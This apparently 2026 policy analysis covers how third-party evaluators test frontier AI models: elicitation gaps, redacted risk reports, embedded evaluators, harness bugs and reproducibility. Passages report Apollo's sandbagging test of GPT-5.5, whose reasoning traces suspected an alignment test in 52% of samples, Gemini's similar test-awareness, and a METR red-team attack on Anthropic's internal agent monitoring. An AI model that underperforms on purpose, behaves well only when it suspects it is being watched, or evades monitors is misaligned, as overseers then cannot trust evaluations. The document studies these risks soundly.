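In two of those examples, outsiders ran all or part of a company's tests and got much higher scores. Meta had concluded from low scores on hacking tests that its model lacked dangerous abilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised the success rate on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion turned out to be right, but its tests had not shown that the model was not dangerous.

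The other example involves RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times as large as the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

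Some gaps of this kind may come from the scoring rule. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its own test of AI research ability, with one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result rose to about 0.72.

Neither outside result was a strict re-run. In Meta's case, the researchers got the higher score because they changed the set-up, and re-running Meta's harness with the same settings would probably have given about 5% again. Both cases come from a list of examples of weak elicitation, so they can't show how often outsiders would get a higher score than the company.

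### What a 2026 risk report reveals

Companies have since begun to publish longer arguments about risk, and Anthropic has asked METR to review several of its reports. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey about the model's use, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that a reader who saw only the summary could not have found.

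METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had had only the report to go on. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. According to an updated version of the review, METR (2026) also used material from an earlier review of another Anthropic report. This material, which ordinary readers did not have, included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

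Anthropic's next report, in August, had a public and a private version. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

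The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it would have been equally consistent with an estimate of 1.2. It left out how close the estimate was to the line and how unsure the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

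### Trusted access

A company can let a few outside evaluators see information it doesn't publish. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's stated reason for not publishing everything was that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in the company's offices with its equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive information.

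In an earlier trial in March 2026, one METR employee used this kind of access to attack part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the three-week exercise uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses. Re-running a public benchmark could not have found them, because they were in Anthropic's own infrastructure.

OpenAI offers narrower access. Since GPT-5, it has let METR and Apollo Research read its models' reasoning traces, the records of their intermediate reasoning during a test. When Apollo evaluated GPT-5.5, it checked whether the model would fail on purpose after being told, in effect, that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered every question correctly in both versions of the main test. But its reasoning traces, unlike its scores, showed moderate or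 stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in a condition without that incentive.

The answers alone look reassuring, but the reasoning traces show that the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. A similar problem arose in October 2026 with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. Apollo Research found that the model misbehaved much less often than its predecessors, but had less confidence in that result because the model more often mentioned that it might be in a test. Access to reasoning traces is voluntary, as Apollo Research (2026) points out, so evaluators can't count on having it for the next model.

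Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project that extends Apollo's work at OpenAI. Six Apollo staff will work inside the company and look for signs that models undermine its efforts to align or control them, during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will be able to learn what Apollo could not check, even where the details stay secret.

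### Conditions for evaluators inside a company

An evaluator who depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.
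- Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only to protect certain critical interests, and within a time limit.
- Companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and evaluators' funding should be secure.
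- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments.

The signatories call such evaluations a complement to wider public access and not a replacement for it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also suggests that evaluators, once inside a company, try to verify or falsify its safety claims. Cotra doubts this can work yet because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses and publish as much evidence as they can. The 2025 reports support this doubt, since nobody can falsify a claim that has no pass mark. Apollo's approach might still help if it pushed companies to state their claims more precisely.

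An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the law's rules on safety frameworks. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that evaluation results are useful. An evaluator inside a company may see strong evidence, but everyone else sees only what the evaluator is free to publish.

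METR's main study at Anthropic shows how little outsiders can sometimes check. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't judge it.

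The conclusion also depends on how METR analysed the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main calculation used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The choice of method matters at least as much as the statistical noise, and a reader without the data can't try another method.

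A committee of the UK Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of reply, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Some outside reviews involve less redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes. The subject may explain the difference, since details of how a company speeds up its research are especially useful to competitors.

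*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It took no payment for the November study, but used free tokens from Anthropic. METR did publish that the February report did not support its own conclusion, which is evidence against the charge that it is too close. That doesn't answer the objection about authority, because METR can't compel Anthropic to show it anything.

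Access doesn't fix a badly designed test either. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests of whether models secretly pursue their own goals, often for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions. Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 included a comparison condition, without which the 52% figure would be hard to interpret.

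Cotra's solution is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. They could also tell careful evaluators from careless or overly friendly ones. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a related point about the arrangement at Anthropic, that expertise and repeatable tests are important alongside access.

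### What companies do with the findings

Even a sound finding may have no visible effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had released since March 2023. The reports contained 1,120 findings about leading models, of which 179 met the paper's criteria for a significant risk.

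For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public. A response counted only if the company named a measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The 86% includes any problems that companies fixed without saying so, so it may overstate how many warnings they ignored. Outsiders can't distinguish those problems from ones that were never fixed. Governments did little more in public. The researchers traced some influence on policy for 40 of 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action.

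Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and that the company publish a plan stating which recommendations it will adopt, so that outsiders can see how it responds. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. Stephen Casper co-wrote this proposal and the Belfer Center study and signed the open letter, so these three sources are not fully independent.

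### Security risks of wider access

Wider access carries its own risk. In 2026, a misconfigured third-party test environment let Claude models reach real systems. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March and used a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

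Bringing evaluators into the company's offices reduces the risk of theft from the evaluator, because sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building. But Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators on site are likely to see more confidential information, sometimes by accident. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take out of the building.

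## Should safety claims rest on tests that others can re-run?

Evaluators inside a company can examine far more than the public can, but everyone else has to trust their judgement. People need less trust when they can run a test themselves. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran five safety benchmarks on 24 models as a step towards standard public results. They complained that the wider community "cannot corroborate" the tests that METR and Apollo Research had run on models before release.

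The argument for re-runnable tests has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evaluation code often contains faults that change scores.
2. The people who write the code miss many of these faults.
3. Others can find the faults only if they can read and run the code.
4. Shared frameworks make this checking cheap.
5. Therefore, a safety claim deserves less weight if nobody else can re-run the test behind it.

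### How well the evidence supports the premises

Audits of public benchmarks leave little doubt that evaluation code often contains serious faults. The evidence for homegrown code is mostly a handful of cases that the owners chose to disclose. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a 3,700-line harness that they built to compare agents on machine-learning research tasks. One part was written in Python and another in Go. A default value in one part hid the verdict that the other had computed, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Neither their automated tests nor their inspection of the output revealed the error, and they found it only by searching the database.

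*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes a scoring error in a safety study. The team's code looked for a model's multiple-choice answer by searching for a capital letter that stood alone. One scaffold tended to produce a single letter, while another produced replies of about 765 characters, in which the search could match the "A" at the start of an ordinary sentence. The two scaffolds seemed to differ by 48 points on a test of factual recall. The search had introduced errors of 32 to 41 points, enough to distort the ranking of the scaffolds.

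Authors do find some of their own faults, but sometimes late. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) reports four defects in its grading code, which the researchers found after writing up their first analysis. The code defined the function that runs the tests but never called it. The researchers had also used this grader to train some of their models, which rewarded them for wrong programs, and had to drop those models from the study. Nobody knows what share of faults authors miss, because papers rarely mention the ones fixed early.

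Outsiders need more than the final score to check a safety claim, but the extra evidence doesn't have to be code they can read and run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) identified four errors in two public leaderboards without running an agent or calling a model, mainly by recomputing published results from saved records. METR found the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's risk report through private access.

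The evidence that shared frameworks make checking quick is the weakest. Liu's search took only a few days because it could use saved records, which a team can also publish from a homegrown harness. A common log format should spare auditors from learning a new one for every team, but nobody seems to have measured how much time this saves. Some users of Inspect Evals repeated the quality checks anyway because they didn't fully trust the shared code.

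### How much weight a claim loses

Suppose a company reports a low score on a hacking test as evidence that its model is safe. If the harness works, a safe model gets a low score 95% of the time and a dangerous model 5% of the time. A low score is then 19 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Now let f be the chance that the harness has a fault that produces a low score whatever the model can do. The ratio becomes

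(f + 0.95(1 − f)) / (f + 0.05(1 − f))

If f, the chance of a fault, is 20%, the ratio falls from 19 to 4. If outside checks reduce f to 5%, the ratio rises to almost 10. The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. An unchecked result is still evidence, but a modest chance of a fault makes it much weaker.

The discount depends on whether anyone has actually checked the test. Publishing code that nobody reads leaves f about where it was, unless the authors take more care because they expect readers. Competent evaluators inside the company can also lower f. An unchecked claim therefore deserves less weight, and letting others re-run the test is one good way to get it checked.

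Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability are especially vulnerable to faulty code. Many harnesses count crashes and missing grades as failures, so a completely broken harness gives any model the score a harmless one would get. A fault like Gilda and Gilda's, which turned failures into successes, would make the model look more dangerous.

### The case for outside measurement

A company that publishes everything can still change its test settings from one model to the next. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported SWE-bench Verified results on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave the model a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, dropped the tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 attempts, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five. Averaging more attempts only reduces noise, but tools and reasoning can change the score itself. Readers who compare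 these scores to see how fast models are improving are therefore partly comparing settings.

One proposal is for independent organisations to produce the scores. A company would give the tester access to a new model at least a week before release, and the tester would publish the results at launch. The tester could run the model in both a standard set-up and the company's own, and report both scores. It could also run one company's private tests on competitors' models without revealing the tasks.

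Supporters point to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. It has updated its tests repeatedly, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. The analogy is limited because a tester can buy a production car but can't easily verify that the model a company submits is the one it later releases. Companies also have little incentive to give up control of flattering numbers, although large customers and governments could insist on independent scores before they buy.

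Some outsiders already test models after release. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with one that Artificial Analysis developed, which tests whether refusals hold up against common attacks. Such an index helps customers compare models, but it comes out too late to inform the decision to release them.

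### When a common set-up gives the wrong answer

A shared set-up can make a model look weaker than it is, as the experiments on scaffolds and token budgets showed. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that an evaluation may support, and each needs a different set-up.

| Claim | Suitable set-up | What to report with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The elicitation, budget and cost, and why the set-up is a fair test of the claimed ability |
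| Comparison: model A does better than model B | The same tasks, grading and budget, with one shared scaffold or a set of standard ones chosen in advance | The shared conditions and their known limits |
| Safeguard strength: the protections withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question, including a custom scaffold if needed | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy and the effort allowed |

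A standard scaffold is therefore better for a leaderboard than for supporting a claim that a model can't help with a serious attack. OpenAI considers a fixed set-up suitable for METR's time horizons because their purpose is to compare models.

This objection applies to sharing one scaffold, which a shared framework doesn't require. A team can build the strongest scaffold it can for one model, run it in Inspect and publish it for outsiders to re-run. Publishing also lets outsiders criticise a company's elicitation, which is useful because weak elicitation is a common complaint about safety reports.

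A standard scaffold could also favor some developers' models over others. OpenAI suggests Codex, its own open-source coding agent, as a possible fixed scaffold for comparing coding agents. Developers may train their models to work well with particular tools, so a competitor's model could be at a disadvantage in Codex. Using several scaffolds, chosen before anyone sees the scores, would make such a disadvantage easier to detect.

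For safety claims, the success rate may matter less than the price of a success. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success when testers get repeated attempts. If each attempt costs $10 and only 5% succeed, an attacker pays an average of $200 per success, which many criminals can afford. This calculation assumes that attackers can recognise a success and that failed attempts have no other consequences, such as account bans.

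### Open code can still be wrong

About 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken even though the benchmark was public, so sharing a test doesn't make it good. But an outsider could audit it quickly only because the tasks were public.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a harder case for supporters of shared code, because its makers built a common harness partly to eliminate frequent coding errors. HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower. Liu traced the gap to the grader, which scores a conversation only when it formally ends. The general scaffold often stopped without triggering that ending, so the grader ran on 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the other scaffold. HAL recorded the ungraded conversations as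 failures.

When Liu graded the missing conversations from the saved records, the general scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, which even an idle agent can do. On tasks that require a change to the database, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%. Those extra successes are more convincing because the agent had made the required change in each one.

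HAL's cost figures were wrong too. In 70 of the 134 runs that Liu checked, the harness counted model replies twice and reported exactly double the true cost. One Claude Opus 4.1 run was listed at $149.98 but actually cost $74.99. Either price is believable for 50 tasks, so a reader had no reason to suspect an error.

An error in shared code affects everyone who uses it. Liu argues that such errors tend to arise where parts written by different people connect. In one case, conversations were graded when they ended, and the scaffold stopped after its closing message. Each choice was reasonable, but together they left half the conversations ungraded. A shared framework connects more parts by more people than a short script does, so it has more places where this can happen.

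People who share code also look for errors in the same place, whereas a fault in a private script rarely gets a second investigator. Liu and one other person had already reported the benchmark fault studied in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) to the maintainers. The later study could therefore start by measuring how the fault produced wrong verdicts when an outside harness read the score after a session.

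Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors that Liu reported to them and added warnings to the leaderboard within five weeks. As of 3 November, however, the leaderboard still showed the original numbers, and the maintainers of τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, had not replied to reports sent to them. Unless someone pays for maintenance, users of the shared code will keep getting errors that are already public.

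Repairs can also introduce new errors. τ²-bench has a command for regrading old conversations under new rules. For four files of telecom tasks, it identified the wrong agent type and rebuilt the environment without some of the tools the agent had used. It issued warnings but continued, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. This case supports the view in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which argues that a single review isn't enough over a benchmark's lifetime. Teams need to recheck the harness whenever part of it changes.

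A second team should also write its own version of the most important tests, since two teams that run the same code will share its bugs. Requiring this for every test would be wasteful, but it seems reasonable when the result could decide whether a company releases a model.

### Public code, private questions

Models can memorise public tests, so a team may want to publish its code but keep the questions secret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* similarly publishes results and methods for 17 benchmarks, but not the questions.

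Outsiders can't find flaws in questions they can't see, though. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from a member of the international network of government institutes, offers a partial solution. Evaluators can describe how they created and validated the questions and publish artificial examples. They can also release some of the questions and keep the rest private. If a model scores 80% on the public questions and 60% on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen the public ones or something close to them.

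The post suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer. A trusted body could check whether questions too dangerous to publish are sound, but the public would still have to rely on its word.

Publishing the grader's rubric makes a score easier to game. Keeping the questions private only partly prevents this, because a model can learn from other examples what the grader rewards.

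### Needs that a general tool doesn't meet

Apollo Research worried about losing control over design when it gave up its own framework, and a team with more unusual needs would have more to lose. Gilda and Gilda changed their harness's output format 13 times in five weeks, usually because their analysis required information they had not thought to record. A team at that stage may work faster with its own code than with a shared framework whose format suits other teams.

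Some safety work doesn't fit a general framework. For example, nobody could package METR's attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring as a set of tasks for others to run.

Neither case justifies keeping everything private. A team can write unusual code and still save complete records in a documented format. It can use a shared framework only for the ordinary parts, such as sandboxes and logs, and write the rest itself. The argument for shared frameworks is strongest for these parts, since a team gains little by writing its own code to restart a container.

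### What each kind of sharing lets an outsider check

A company can call its evaluation "open" after sharing very different things.

| What the team shares | What an outsider can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | How the code runs tasks, handles errors and writes logs | Whether this test's tasks and grading are sound |
| The tasks | Whether the instructions are clear and the tasks solvable | How the model performed |
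| The grader | Whether it accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones | Which verdicts it gave in this evaluation |
| The transcripts and saved work | Whether the agent cheated, crashed or went ungraded | Whether a new run would give a similar result |
| The model | How it performs on tests that the outsider chooses | Whether the company's own test was sound |

Sharing only the framework reveals the least, and the items are more useful together. With the transcripts and the grader, an outsider can regrade the work and recalculate the score. With the tasks as well, they can tell whether a failure was the model's fault. A full re-run also requires the model, scaffold and settings. A company that can't release its model could still allow most of the checks that have exposed faults so far by sharing the tasks, grader and transcripts, at least with trusted outsiders.

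Transcripts need to distinguish the agent's actions from the grader's. HAL's archive lists the actions taken in each airline conversation, but Liu found that 68% of 2,334 records included actions the grader had added while working out the correct result. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the list showed the complete correct sequence. Anyone who judged the agent by that list would have credited it with the grader's actions.

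Even an outsider with everything needed to re-run a company's test could confirm only the result, and the company's claim usually goes further. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives an example from biology. A model's ability to spot errors added to a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that it can help a person fix a failed experiment. Re-running the error-spotting test wouldn't show whether it can. That would take a different test, such as giving people real failed experiments to fix with and without the model's help.

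### What the guidance asks evaluators to report

Several organisations published advice on evaluations in 2026. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* starts from the principle that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". OpenAI advised outside evaluators of leading models, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advised evaluators who run existing automated tests. Anthropic also has guidance, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, for researchers who apply for its wellbeing grants.

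OpenAI, the international network and Anthropic's wellbeing guidance all advise evaluators to define what a test is meant to show and to read samples of the transcripts. The network and the wellbeing guidance also recommend checking model graders against human judgement. The wellbeing guidance suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests and 100 for complex conversations.

These sources differ most on what outsiders should receive. OpenAI asks for the most detail about the scaffold, budget and elicitation, but allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. The international network tells evaluators to keep full logs and the exact code version, but doesn't tell them to publish either. AAIMES Network wants enough detail for others to repeat an evaluation "where feasible". Only the wellbeing guidance plainly asks evaluators to release enough material, such as open code and data,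 for a third party to reproduce the results.

Anthropic therefore asks more of its grant applicants in this respect than it has of its own risk reports. This is partly justified because tests of wellbeing usually contain fewer dangerous details than tests of hacking or weapons. But that doesn't explain why a company couldn't publish the code and transcripts of its less sensitive tests.

OpenAI's playbook, the international network's guidance, the AAIMES post and the wellbeing guidance all leave out two requirements that would have helped in cases described earlier. One is that evaluators state what score would have changed their conclusion, which was missing from OpenAI's report on o3 and biological threats. The network comes close by describing preregistration as best practice, but evaluators can agree on their experiments and draft their report before testing the model, as it advises, without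 naming a pass mark.

They also don't ask for the share of attempts that the grader graded. Liu recommends publishing this figure, which is easy to calculate. If HAL had shown "51% graded" beside the general scaffold's score, readers would have known at once that something was wrong.

A larger gap is that the shared guidance is most detailed for tests of what a model can do and offers much less for tests of what it tends to do. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. But the international network's guidance leaves out tests of propensity, agents and safeguards, and OpenAI says that it does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour.
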